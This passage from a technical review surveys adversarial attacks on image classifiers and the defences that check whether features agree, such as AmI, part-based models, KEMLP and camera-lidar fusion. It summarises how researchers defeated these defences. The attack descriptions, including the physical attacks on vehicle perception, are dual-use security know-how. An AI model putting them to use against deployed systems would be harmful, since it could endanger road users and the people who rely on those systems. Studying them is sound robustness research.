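where each t might rotate, darken or blur the picture. Athalye, in *A Step-by-Step Guide to Synthesizing Adversarial Examples*, describes how to build such a robust example and concludes that attacks in the physical world are a real security concern. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues mention 3D-printed objects that a network misclassified from many angles and under different lighting. The extra requirement has a price, because a perturbation that must work under every distortion generally has to be larger than one that must work only once.

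| Attack | What the attacker needs | What a person sees | After printing and photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation of one picture | The picture, and gradients, a substitute model or many queries | Usually nothing | Sometimes works, more reliably if the attacker simulated distortions |
| Computed patch | Gradients of the target or of similar models, but not the picture | A strange or out-of-place sticker | Average target probability of 0.312 for ten selected patches |
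| Pasted natural object | Knowledge of which object misleads the network | An ordinary object in an odd place | Not measured by Casper and colleagues |
| Written label | A model that responds to text | A legible wrong word | Handwritten labels work about as well as digital ones |

The attacks that require the least technical knowledge are also the easiest for a person to notice. Patches fall in between on both measures, and they too can work without access to the target network. Casper and colleagues built patches against a group of seven networks, then tested them on a ResNet-50 outside the group. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction made the ResNet-50 assign the target class an average probability above 0.1, a hundred times what an even split among 1,000 classes would give.

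A visible change to an image exposes an attack only if someone is looking at the image. Casper and colleagues point to a case in which people got pornographic images past automatic filters by visibly inserting other pictures into them.

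## What it costs to fake several features at once

The attacks described so far need to change only one output, the class label. In *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins*, Armstrong hoped that attacks would get harder with each additional feature, such as fur or wings, that the attacker also had to fake. How much harder depends on whether altering the picture to change one feature detector's output also changes the outputs of the others.

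### The smallest perturbation that moves every detector

Take k detectors whose outputs change linearly with the picture, which is roughly true of any smooth detector if the changes are small enough. Scale each one so that its gradient has length 1. Shifting the picture by a distance d along the gradient then changes the output by d. The attacker has to move every output by a margin m, up for some features and down for others. For a feature that has to go down, reverse the gradient, so that u₁ to uₖ are the directions the attacker needs. The perturbation δ must satisfy

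uᵢ · δ ≥ m for every i from 1 to k.

Suppose every pair of these directions has the same correlation r = uᵢ · uⱼ, which is the cosine of the angle between them. The directions coincide at r = 1 and are at right angles at r = 0. When r is negative, a step along one feature's direction moves the input backward along the others.

Adding the k conditions together gives (u₁ + … + uₖ) · δ ≥ km. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the length of δ is at least km divided by the length of the sum. The squared length of the sum contains k terms equal to 1 and k(k − 1) terms equal to r. The smallest possible L2 size of δ is therefore

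km / √(k + k(k − 1)r) = m × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)).

The attacker reaches this minimum by moving straight along the sum of the directions, which shifts all k detectors equally.

| Correlation r | 2 detectors | 10 detectors | 100 detectors | Limit as detectors are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.49m | 10m | Impossible arrangement | Impossible arrangement |
| 0 | 1.41m | 3.16m | 10m | None |
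| 0.1 | 1.35m | 2.29m | 3.03m | 3.16m |
| 0.5 | 1.15m | 1.35m | 1.41m | 1.41m |
| 0.9 | 1.03m | 1.05m | 1.05m | 1.05m |

Fooling ten detectors whose directions are at right angles takes a perturbation about three times as large as fooling one, and fooling a hundred takes one ten times as large. If every pair of detectors has the same positive correlation r, the required size levels off at m/√r, where m is the size needed for one detector, however many detectors the defender adds. The required size climbs steeply only when the correlation is negative, and for k detectors r can't go below −1/(k − 1). At that limit, the k directions add up to zero, and no perturbation can move all the detectors the way the attacker wants.

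Changing several features at once would give the pig image limited protection even if the features' directions were at right angles to each other. Faking ten such features, each as hard to move as the label, would raise the L2 size of the perturbation from about 2.6 to about 8.2. Spread evenly over the picture, that perturbation would change each value by 0.016, or four steps on the 256-step brightness scale. The attacker would have to fake about 400 such features before the average change reached 0.1, which a person would probably notice.

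An attack on several linear detectors at once still amounts to moving the input in a straight line, but the direction is a compromise between the detectors, and the attacker has to move further along it. Armstrong told a commenter who challenged him that an attack on several features no longer amounts to moving in a straight line, which is wrong for linear detectors.

The commenter's calculation uses the same geometry but assumes that the detectors add up to a label, so only their total has to move by a fixed amount. Spreading that change over ten detectors at right angles to each other makes the perturbation 3.16 times smaller than moving one detector alone. Using more features shrinks the required perturbation when the features are added together, as they mostly are in an ordinary classifier, but enlarges it when each feature has to cross its own threshold.

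### Correlated in the network or in the world

r describes the gradients of the detectors, and features that often occur together can still have a low r. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that always appeared together tended to end up at right angles. If a real classifier stored wings and fuselage that way, r would be 0, and an attacker who wanted to switch both on would need a perturbation √2 times as large as for one feature, even though nearly every airliner has both.

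Fur and fuselage never occur together, and the toy networks tended to store such features in opposite directions. The attacker wants to activate the fuselage detector and suppress the fur detector. Because the two gradients are opposite, reversing the fur gradient makes them coincide, so r = 1 and faking the second feature takes no extra perturbation. This pair would therefore need the smallest perturbation to fake, although Armstrong expected it to give the attacker trouble.

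Keeping the fur reading unchanged could require a larger perturbation than lowering it. Suppose the direction that raises the airliner score has a correlation of 0.9 with the direction that lowers the fur reading. An attacker who cares only about the label can raise the airliner score by m with a perturbation of size m, and the fur reading falls by 0.9m as a side effect. Lowering the fur reading by the full m increases the required size to 1.03m. Keeping it unchanged requires m/√(1 − 0.9²), or 2.29m. With these numbers, the furry airliner of Armstrong's example needs a perturbation more than twice as large as an airliner without fur does.

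Finding out which of these cases applies to a real network requires experiments. Researchers have come closest to measuring this in networks that perform several tasks on the same picture.

### A theorem about several tasks

A multi-task network has a shared backbone that computes features from the picture, and a separate decoder for each task. One decoder might assign every pixel to a kind of object (segmentation), while another estimates how far away each pixel is. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that deep networks are fragile partly because engineers train them on too few tasks.

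Their theorem concerns an attacker who tries to raise the average loss over M tasks. They define vulnerability as the largest change in that average within the budget. For a very small perturbation, this is proportional to the length of the average of the tasks' gradients. If the gradients have a mean of zero and the same distribution for every task, the vulnerability is proportional to

√[(1 + (2/M) × S) / M],

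where S adds up, over all pairs of tasks, the covariance of their two gradients divided by the variance of one. When every pair has the same correlation r, S is M(M − 1)r/2 and the expression becomes √((1 + (M − 1)r)/M). This is the joint-cost factor turned upside down, with M in place of k. If a perturbation of a given size changes the average loss half as much, the attacker needs one twice as large for the same effect. For independent tasks, vulnerability falls as 1/√M, and Mao and colleagues point out that an infinite number of uncorrelated tasks would make it impossible to fool them all.

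The theorem makes the restrictive assumption that every gradient has the same distribution, so no task is easier to attack than another. The proof also measures perturbations in the L2 norm, whereas the experiments used L∞ attacks. Finally, the theorem covers only attacks on all the tasks together. It does not imply that a second task protects the first from an attacker who ignores the second, such as someone who wants the label "airliner" and doesn't care about the wings.

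Mao and colleagues first tested the prediction by treating each output pixel of a segmentation network as its own task. They chose random sets of pixels and measured the length of the joint gradient, which shrank as they added pixels, quickly at first and then more slowly. They attribute the slowdown to correlation between pixels, since larger random sets include more neighbours. Adding whole tasks one at a time also shortened the joint gradient, except when they added depth estimation, whose outputs and losses can be very large.

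They then attacked only one task in models trained on two. They took 11 tasks from Taskonomy, a collection of photographs of indoor scenes, and paired each main task with every other task as a helper, which gave 110 models. The attacks on the main task used 50 steps of projected gradient descent and an L∞ budget of 4 brightness steps. In 90 of the 110 models, performance on the main task under attack was better than that of a network trained on that task alone. The average relative improvement over all 110 was 10.23%.

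Results varied widely around the average. Adding segmentation as a second training task improved one kind of depth estimation under attack by 59%, while adding reshading made another kind 17% worse. Large relative gains can also start from very poor performance. On street scenes, a segmentation model scored 48.6 out of 100 for overlap with the correct regions on clean images and 10.2 after a 100-step attack. One of the multi-task versions scored 11.2 under the same attack, recovering about one of the 38 points lost.

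### A larger replication

*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the work with 935 models trained on many combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. The earlier conclusions held under L2 attacks. Under L∞ attacks, extra tasks did not reliably make a network more robust, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. The benefit was also unreliable at attack budgets above 4/255, the budget Mao and colleagues had used for their 110 models. Some of the models were built on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which are larger than the ResNet-18 that Mao and colleagues used on Taskonomy. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task models built on these larger networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

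The choice of norm can matter even in the simplest linear case. Suppose a fur detector reads only the left half of the picture and a wing detector reads only the right half. Their gradients are at right angles, so an L2 attacker needs a perturbation 1.41 times as large to move both detectors as to move one. An L∞ attacker can move both with the same perturbation limit, because the limit applies to each pixel separately and moving one detector leaves the other half of the picture unused. Now suppose both detectors read every pixel with equally large weights, but the weights have opposite signs in half of the pixels. The gradients are again at right angles, but the L∞ attacker can use only the pixels where the signs agree and needs twice the limit to move both detectors. The correlation r alone therefore does not determine how much larger the perturbation must be under L∞. This could explain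 some of the difference between the norms, though other properties of the networks probably contribute.

Adding a helper task did not reliably make the main task less vulnerable in the detailed results from Ghamizi and colleagues. They report all 20 pairings of a main task and a helper from a set of five tasks, with both tasks weighted equally in training. When they attacked the main task with projected gradient descent at 8/255, the helper had made it less vulnerable in 11 of the 20 pairs. With Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts its own step size, the number fell to 9.

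For one task, finding the edges where one object hides another, every helper reduced the damage from the ordinary attack but increased it under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack. Under the ordinary attack, the error of a network trained only on this task rose by 22.6 times its clean value, and the helpers brought that rise down to between 12.9 and 19.3 times. Under Auto-PGD, the same network's error rose by 82 times its clean value, and with helpers it rose by 135 to 172 times.

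Ghamizi and colleagues think the number of tasks matters less than how fragile each one is. They prove that, with equal weights, adding a task can raise the vulnerability by at most

ε × (average gradient length of the new task + the largest such average among the existing tasks).

The number of tasks does not appear in this expression. But the expression is an upper limit and never negative, so it cannot show that a particular task does harm. In a more informative experiment, they trained one model on five tasks and extended the attack from one task to all five, one at a time. Vulnerability often increased, mostly when segmentation was added. The theorem of Mao and colleagues rules this out by assuming that all tasks are equally fragile.

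They also weighted the tasks differently during training to stop one from dominating. For segmentation with a depth helper, this cut the rise in error under ordinary projected gradient descent from 86% to 52%. Under Auto-PGD the rises were 91% and 92%, so the apparent protection disappeared. Mao and colleagues had given their helpers a weight of only 0.1 or 0.01, against 1 for the main task, and did not use Auto-PGD, though they found that running their own attack for more than 50 steps made little difference. Some of their 10% may still reflect an attack that was too weak, but the replication does not prove this because it used different weights.

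A well-chosen auxiliary task can still reduce vulnerability. In most cases, at least one two-task model remained less vulnerable than the network trained on the main task alone, even under the stronger attacks. A defender can save compute by searching for good pairs in ResNet-18, because the vulnerability of pairs there correlated at 0.94 with their vulnerability in ResNet-50.

### Attacking every task with one perturbation

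An attacker who wants to spoil several outputs has to combine their gradients, and simply adding them works badly if one is much larger than the rest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, found that segmentation dominated the sum, so that an attack on the total loss behaved much like an attack on segmentation alone. Their remedy is to divide each task's gradient by that task's current loss before adding:

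direction = sign(gradient₁/loss₁ + gradient₂/loss₂ + …).

In an invented example, the segmentation loss is 2 and brightening a certain pixel raises it at a rate of 4. The depth loss is 0.1 and brightening the pixel lowers it at a rate of 0.3. The plain sum of the rates is 4 − 0.3 = +3.7, so the attacker would brighten the pixel. The balanced sum divides each rate by its loss, which gives 4/2 − 0.3/0.1 = −1, so the attacker darkens the pixel. The balanced attack aims to maximize the average percentage rise in the losses, so tasks with small losses count as much as tasks with large ones.

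Zhang and colleagues tested this on photographs of rooms with three tasks: segmentation, depth and the direction each surface faces. Some of their models shared the whole backbone, while at the other extreme three separate networks shared nothing. With changes limited to 8 brightness steps, the summed attack cut the average performance of the three separate networks by 51%, and the balanced attack cut it by 73%. One faint perturbation can therefore badly degrade three networks that share no layers. This fits the formula, in which fooling three detectors at right angles takes a perturbation only 1.73 times as large as fooling one. The balanced attack did the most damage in 7 of the 8 models in their main comparison for this dataset, and in 6 of 8 for Taskonomy.

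The fully shared model was the exception on the room photographs. Attacking depth alone cut its average performance by 106%, compared with 89% for the balanced attack. (The drop can exceed 100% because an error can more than double.) Depth errors weigh heavily in this average, so it does not show that the attack harmed all three tasks equally, but it does suggest that the attacker gained little by also targeting the other two.

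Zhang and colleagues measured this spillover directly by attacking one task at a time and dividing the average damage to the other tasks by the damage to the targeted task. They compared six models, from fully separate to fully shared.

| Task under attack | Nothing shared | All layers shared | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.02 | 0.46 | 23 times |
| Depth | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.875 times |
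| Surface direction | 0.17 | 0.53 | 3.12 times |

The factor of 23 is large mainly because the starting value was close to zero. The figures for full sharing are more useful. There, an attack on segmentation or surface direction did about half as much relative damage to the tasks it had not targeted as to the one it targeted. Sharing layers therefore seems to increase r in the formula. *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024), which uses the shared backbone to attack tasks whose outputs the attacker cannot see, reports that similarity between tasks has the same effect.

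This fits poorly with the idea that versatile systems resist attacks better, because engineers share layers to make one network versatile. But none of these attackers had to produce a *particular* wrong answer. A ruined depth map counts as a success whether or not it agrees with the ruined segmentation. Faking an airliner convincingly would require the features for wings, fuselage and fur to take specific values that fit together, and testing this well would require named features.

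### Do the wings follow the label?

In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes*, Gulshad, Akata and colleagues (2019) ran nearly the experiment needed to test Armstrong's pig example. They used three image datasets that list attributes for each class. One covers 200 bird species and 312 attributes, such as "red belly" and "blue head", and another covers 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. They fine-tuned a ResNet-152 to predict the class, then trained a linear map to predict attributes from the network's features. They designed the attack only to change the predicted class.

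*Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019) reports that, for most of the altered images, the predicted attributes were closer to the wrong class's list than to the correct one. In the paper's leading example, the network correctly labelled a painted bunting, and the attribute predictor reported a red belly and a blue head. After the attack changed the label to "herring gull", the predicted attributes also changed, to a white belly and a white head, which are right for a gull but wrong for the bird in the picture.

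This matches the commenter's prediction that a layer containing concepts such as fur and wings would be almost as badly fooled as the label. But at the smallest budget, 0.01, the attributes were fooled less than the label. The bird classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 31%. The researchers also classified each bird by finding the species whose list best matched its predicted attributes, and the accuracy of this method fell only from 77% to roughly 57%. So for at least a quarter of the bird pictures, the attributes still pointed to the correct species while the label was wrong, which is the kind of conflict Armstrong imagined.

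For the 50 kinds of animal, both methods lost around 20 points, so there was less conflict to find, but the attribute values moved only part of the way towards the wrong class. Gulshad and colleagues explain that a small change in attributes is enough to confuse broad categories like these, while similar birds share so many attributes that many of them must change. The claim about birds is hard to follow, because classes that share most of their attributes have fewer left to differ in. A simpler explanation may be that the label and attribute predictors weight the network's features somewhat differently, so an attack on one doesn't fully carry over to the other.

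The design of the experiment also makes the predicted attributes likely to change with the label. The attribute lists describe classes, not individual photographs, so the predictor learned to associate gull pictures with "white belly" without having to detect the belly's color, and its output partly restates the class. A predictor trained on labels for individual pictures, including some of gulls with dirty bellies, might have changed its predictions less. The distance measurements also used only the 20% of attributes that changed most, which makes the shift look larger than it would over the whole list.

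A second detector gave a different result. Gulshad and colleagues used Faster R-CNN, a network that draws boxes around objects and their parts, to look for the predicted attributes in the altered pictures. They had trained it separately on another collection of photographs, and nobody had attacked it. It found attributes that the two classes shared, such as a brown wing or a long tail, but not those that belonged only to the wrong class, such as a multicoloured breast. The perturbation had changed the attacked network's features without producing evidence that the other network could detect.

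They illustrate this with example pictures but do not count how often it happened, and no one tried to fool both networks at once. The result supports only the claim that an attack on a label does not automatically carry over to a separately trained detector. Tests of systems built to make such comparisons are needed to find out whether the second network would make things much harder for a determined attacker.

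### Copying a whole layer

An attacker does not have to work through a list of features. Wiyatno and colleagues describe an attack by Sabour and colleagues that copies the internal state of the network instead. The attacker starts with two pictures, say the pig and a particular photograph of an airliner, and chooses a layer l. Writing f_l for the list of numbers that the layer outputs, the attacker searches for an image x′ that will

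minimise the squared L2 distance between f_l(x′) and f_l(airliner photograph), subject to the L∞ distance between x′ and the pig being less than ε.

The objective does not include the class label, but if the layer's values match those for the airliner, everything the network computes from that layer will match too, including the label. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Sabour and colleagues showed that attackers can make an image's internal representation resemble that of an image from a different class. They also reconstructed pictures from a layer's values. Wiyatno and colleagues report that these reconstructions resembled the target picture, even though the altered image had to stay close to the source.

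Suppose that, with a perturbation of size D, an attacker can make an image of a pig produce the same activations in one layer of a network as an image of a real airliner. Then faking any set of the airliner's features that the network computes from that layer alone takes a perturbation of at most D, however many features the set contains. A check on whether wings, fur and fuselage agree would find no conflict, because a real airliner produced the copied activations. In practice the copy is approximate, and a sensitive check might detect remaining traces of the pig. Most attackers also don't need to copy the whole layer, so D may be much larger than the perturbation needed to change the label.

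The ceiling applies only to features computed after the layer in question. An attacker has less room to shift features in earlier layers. A detector in the first layer might read a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, which is 27 values. If no value changes by more than 0.005, the detector's output cannot move by more than 0.5% of its full range, whatever its weights. The many small changes that produce a large shift in a late layer therefore add up to little here. That supports the commenter's other guess, that an attacker would have more trouble with edges and dots than with fur and wings. But edges and dots are poor evidence of whether a picture shows a pig, and a defender who builds a better detector on top of them is again adding up many small signals.

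### When extra features are worth something

The number of features is a poor guide to how large a perturbation an attacker needs. If the directions the attacker needs have a correlation of 0.5, going from ten detectors to a hundred increases the required perturbation by 4%. A network that learns many more concepts but reads them all from the same late layer may not be noticeably harder to attack. The results of Gulshad and colleagues suggest that changing the label often changes such features too, without any extra perturbation, and those of Zhang and colleagues suggest that sharing more layers makes this more likely.

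Faking several features at once takes a larger perturbation than faking one when their detectors need different changes to the picture and some mechanism rejects the input unless all the features pass. Detectors trained separately on other data may have different gradients. In Gulshad and colleagues' examples, Faster R-CNN could not find the attributes that belonged only to the wrong class. But separate training offers no guarantee, because perturbations often transfer between networks that have learned the same faint patterns. If the gradients are merely unrelated, the required perturbation grows as the square root of the number of detectors, starting from a size nobody can see. To make the attack hard, a defender needs detectors with conflicting gradients, so that a change to a picture of a pig that raises one detector's airliner score lowers another's. Ordinary training does not particularly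 encourage such detectors to develop.

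## Defences that check whether features agree

Some defences add the missing comparison between features. They compute several features of the input and check them against a rule about which features belong together. If the features break the rule, the defence rejects the input or corrects its label. UnMask, which Freitas and colleagues published in 2020, comes close to what Armstrong imagined. One network labels the picture while another outlines the parts of the object. If the label is "airliner" but the parts are a snout, four legs and a tail, UnMask treats the picture as an attack.

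In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2022), Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues note that UnMask's designers did not test it against an adaptive attack, which would search for an input that satisfies the rule.

### Facial attributes

Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, built AmI to detect adversarial inputs to VGG-Face, a network that names the person in a photograph. They assumed that the network recognises unaltered faces mainly by attributes people can see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and altered ones by something else.

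To find the neurons that respond to noses, they pasted other people's noses onto a face and noted which neurons changed by more than the median for their layer. They then pasted the original nose onto other faces and noted which neurons changed by no more than the median. They called the neurons on both lists "witnesses" for the nose. Ten photographs were enough. No attribute had more than 19 witnesses in any layer, although the layers have between 64 and 4,096 neurons.

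AmI runs each picture through the original network and through a copy that amplifies the witnesses and damps other unusually active neurons. If the two networks identify different people, AmI rejects the picture. Across seven kinds of attack, it detected 94% of altered pictures on average and wrongly rejected 9.91% of unaltered ones. For one patch attack, the detections came mainly from damping the other neurons, which detected 94% of the pictures by itself, while amplifying the witnesses alone detected only 8%.

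Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, defeated AmI by attacking only the original network. He picked a wrong person at random, made a high-confidence adversarial example that the network identified as that person, and checked whether AmI's modified copy of the network gave the same wrong name. If it did not, he tried again. With an L∞ budget of 0.01, he succeeded on every picture, after a median of 25 attempts.

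If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, a median of 25 attempts would imply a success rate of about 2.7% per attempt. AmI could therefore have caught about 97% of attempts without stopping any attacker, because an attacker with a copy of the detector can discard the failures in private. Carlini expected an attack aimed at both networks to be much more efficient. The two networks have the same weights apart from the amplification and damping, so a perturbation that fools one is likely to push the other in a similar direction.

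*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) disputes Carlini's evaluation and finds that AmI is very sensitive to its settings. Other settings may well catch Carlini's examples, since he selected them to pass the original settings. But a fair test of new settings would let the attacker select new examples to pass those settings too.

### Parts of an object

AmI checks a label that the network has already produced. Sitawarin and colleagues instead built a model whose label depends on the object's parts. The model assigns every pixel to a part, such as a head or a foot, or to the background. A tiny classifier then predicts the label without access to the image itself. In one version, its input is five numbers for each part: a confidence score, two coordinates for the centre, and two measures of spread that represent height and width.

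They trained both stages together, using adversarial training throughout, on pictures in which people had outlined the parts. The table gives results for Part-ImageNet, a set of photographs they sorted into 11 broad categories. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, which they set here to favour clean accuracy.

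| Training method | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | ResNet-50 | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Standard adversarial training | Part model | 86.5% | 39.2% |
| TRADES | ResNet-50 | 90.6% | 7.7% |
| TRADES | Part model | 90.8% | 24.1% |

The part model is better on both measures, but the part labels raised only its clean accuracy. When the researchers trained the same architecture by the standard method without part labels, clean accuracy fell to 78.1%, while robust accuracy was 39.9%, slightly higher than with the labels. The labels may still help robustness indirectly, since training can sacrifice some of the added clean accuracy to make the model more robust.

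Sitawarin and colleagues also designed attacks for this defence. One increased the errors in the parts and the label together, and others first searched for the worst map of the parts, then started from it. None did better than AutoAttack, which makes the defence's robust accuracies more credible.

AutoAttack still fooled the part model on more than half of the pictures it had classified correctly. In the examples that Sitawarin and colleagues show, successful attacks mostly left the outlines of the parts in place but changed which animal or object the model assigned them to. The label depended only on the parts, so the attacker had to fake them, and one faint perturbation changed most of them together. The tiny classifier also learned only from real objects, so nothing in its training specifically taught it to reject a body with the wrong head.

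*Feature Averaging* (2024) studies a setting where single neurons encode several features at once, which makes the classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples that combine several features. More detailed labels made the classifier more robust, both in the theory and in experiments.

The gain on a larger task was small. For *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 50 annotators spend about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 100 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They used the parts as an extra training task and dropped that task when classifying new pictures. Robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 38.1% to 39.1%, with a margin of error of up to half a point on each figure. Accuracy under an L2 attack not used in training rose more, from 21.6% to 24.3%. A version that classified pictures from an explicit map of the parts reached 38.7% at 4/255, with more than twice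 as many parameters.

The same paper warns that ROCK, an earlier part-based defence, may look more robust than it is because one of its steps has no usable gradient. Part checks also depend on segmentation networks, which researchers may have tested with attacks that were too weak. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, re-tested well-known robust segmentation models with a more varied set of strong attacks and found most of them far more sensitive than earlier work had reported.

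### Logical rules between detectors

A part model learns from data how parts relate to a label, but engineers can write the relation down for road signs, because every stop sign is an octagon. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built KEMLP, which uses such rules to combine a main classifier with separate detectors for properties such as colour, shape and written content. In a "preventative" rule, the property is necessary for the label, so a missing octagon counts against "stop sign", while in a "permissive" rule the property is sufficient, so its presence counts in favour of the label.

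Each rule has a weight, which the system learns from examples. For each possible answer, KEMLP adds up the weights of the rules that the answer satisfies, including one for agreeing with the main classifier, and turns the totals into probabilities as a softmax does. In an invented example, the main classifier has a weight of 2 and the octagon rule a weight of 3. An attacker makes the main classifier report a stop sign on a rectangular sign, but the shape detector finds no octagon. "Stop sign" scores 2 and "not a stop sign" scores 3, so the false label gets a probability of 27%. If the attacker also makes the shape detector report an octagon, both answers satisfy the octagon rule, the scores become 5 and 3, and the false label's probability rises to 88%.

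The table shows results on 12 types of German traffic sign. The main classifier had ordinary training, and the attacker changed each pixel by at most the stated number of brightness steps.

| Largest change | Main classifier alone | KEMLP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| 4 steps | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| 8 steps | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| 16 steps | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| 32 steps | 3.6% | 26.1% |

KEMLP also improved on adversarial training. A main classifier trained against changes of 8 steps was 71.8% accurate against attacks of that size, and adding the rules raised this to 81.6%. Against physical attacks on stop signs, KEMLP raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 5% to 87.5%. The percentages in that test differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which suggests it used only about 40 pictures.

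However, the white-box attacks in these tests used the gradients of the main classifier alone. The results therefore show how often the other detectors correct the main classifier when the attacker ignores them. Gürel and colleagues also trained a substitute for the whole system and transferred attacks from it, and KEMLP still did better than the main classifier. But a transferred attack is usually weaker than one that uses the gradients of every detector.

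Their theory makes the same favourable assumption. In one simplified case, the main classifier is always right on natural inputs and always wrong on adversarial ones. It has n helpers of each kind, all with the same true-detection rate t and false-detection rate f, whether or not the input is adversarial. KEMLP's accuracy, averaged over both kinds of input, is then at least

1 − e^(−2n(t − f)²).

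With t = 0.8, f = 0.3 and ten helpers of each kind, this gives 99.3%. The proof assumes that the helpers make errors independently given the true label. The guarantee does not apply to an adaptive attacker, who looks for a single change that makes them all wrong at once. How much protection remains depends on how strongly the detectors' gradients correlate, which the experiments did not measure.

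### Other objects in the scene

A defence can also check whether the objects in a picture belong together. A picture with a kitchen table probably contains chairs, and one with birds on a lawn probably does not contain a table. In 2020 Li, Zhu and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by looking for objects that do not fit their context. Many object detectors, which locate and label the objects in a picture, also use the surroundings without an explicit rule.

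*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (Cai, Xie and colleagues, 2021) showed how an attacker can fake the context as well. Cai and colleagues measured how often pairs of objects occur together in ordinary photographs, how far apart they usually are, and how large they usually are. In their example, the attacker wants a detector to report one of two birds as a table. In their statistics, a chair accompanies a table with a probability of 0.46, so the attacker makes the detector report the second bird as a chair. If that is not enough, the attacker makes the detector report another chair in an empty part of the picture, of a typical size and at a typical distance from the table.

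The attack begins with the first bird alone and adds these "helper objects" one at a time. At each stage, the attacker uses the gradients of several detectors they control to alter the image, then tests it on the target detector, whose gradients are unavailable. The attack stops when the target detects a table or no helper objects remain, after at most six queries. Faking the context raised the success rate on unseen detectors by an average of more than 10 percentage points over attacks that ignored it.

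Here, faking more outputs made the attack more successful, the reverse of what Armstrong hoped. The target detectors had learned that tables and chairs go together, so a false chair counted as evidence for the false table. But Cai and colleagues tested ordinary object detectors, so the result does not show how often the attack would pass a separate check such as Li and Zhu's. If that check relied on co-occurrence, an attacker could learn the same statistics from public photographs. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) then studied attacks that do not need even those few queries.

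### Camera and lidar

All the detectors described so far read the same pixels. Many self-driving vehicles combine a camera with lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. Changing the camera's pixels doesn't affect the lidar measurements, so the two sensors come closer to providing the separate evidence that a consistency check needs. This protection works only if the attacker can't deceive both sensors at once.

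Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, challenged this assumption with a single physical object. Its shape determines both how it looks to the camera and where the laser pulses bounce back, so the attacker can search for a shape that makes the combined system miss it. They could not apply a gradient search directly, because neither the path from a solid shape to the sensor readings nor the summaries that lidar systems compute for each grid cell were differentiable. Cao and colleagues designed their attack to work around both problems, 3D-printed the resulting objects, and recorded them with real cameras and lidar. They report that the attack also transferred to other methods of combining the sensors.

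An attacker can get past a consistency check more easily by making an object disappear than by disguising it as something else. If the camera and the lidar both show an empty road, their outputs agree and the vehicle has no conflict to detect. To make both sensors show a particular false object, the attacker would have to match its position, size and shape across two kinds of measurement.

The attacker must also build something and put it on the road, which is harder than editing an image file. Still, *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes multi-sensor fusion as an emerging threat.

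### How probable is the picture?

Engineers have to choose the rules in these systems and cannot list every combination that never occurs. A generative classifier is meant to learn these combinations from data instead. It models how probable a picture x is within each class, p(x | class), multiplies this by how common the class is, and picks the class with the largest product. It can also reject a picture that is improbable under every class.

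Suppose a typical picture of a pig has a log-probability of about −500 under the pig model. A pig with a fuselage might score −900 under the pig model and −910 under the airliner model. Comparing the two scores gives a confident answer of "pig", because a difference of 10 means odds of about 22,000 to one. The rejection rule instead compares −900 with the usual −500 and rejects the picture.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues built an influential classifier of this kind in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018). They trained a separate generative network for each handwritten digit. To classify a picture, the system searches for the best reconstruction each network can produce and compares the results, an approach called analysis by synthesis. It did well against perturbations measured under several norms, including those produced by an attack designed for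 it, and many of its adversarial examples also looked ambiguous to people.

Geometry explains part of this success. If we ignore a term that penalises unusual reconstructions, each class is scored by d, the L2 distance from the picture to the closest image that the class's network can generate. A perturbation of size s can change d by at most s. If d is 4 for the correct class and 10 for the nearest rival, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 3 to make them equal. In general, a perturbation smaller than half the gap between the two distances can't change the label.

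This gap tends to be small for photographs because no network reproduces every hair or blade of grass. The distances might be 40 and 41, which guarantees safety only against changes of up to 0.5. The class also accounts for very little of a photograph's total probability. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a good generative model needs roughly 3 bits to describe each, or about 9,000 bits. Naming one of ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits, so a slight error in modelling the background can outweigh all the evidence about the object.

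Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, found that conditional generative classifiers could be robust on handwritten digits but were not at all robust on CIFAR-10. They also proved that even a nearly optimal generative classifier is not guaranteed to detect adversarial inputs.

Diffusion models revived the approach. These models learn to remove random noise from pictures, and many can be guided by a class name. To use one as a classifier, engineers add noise to a picture at many levels, have the model predict the noise given each class name, and choose the class with the smallest average error. The average error for each class estimates how improbable the picture is under that class.

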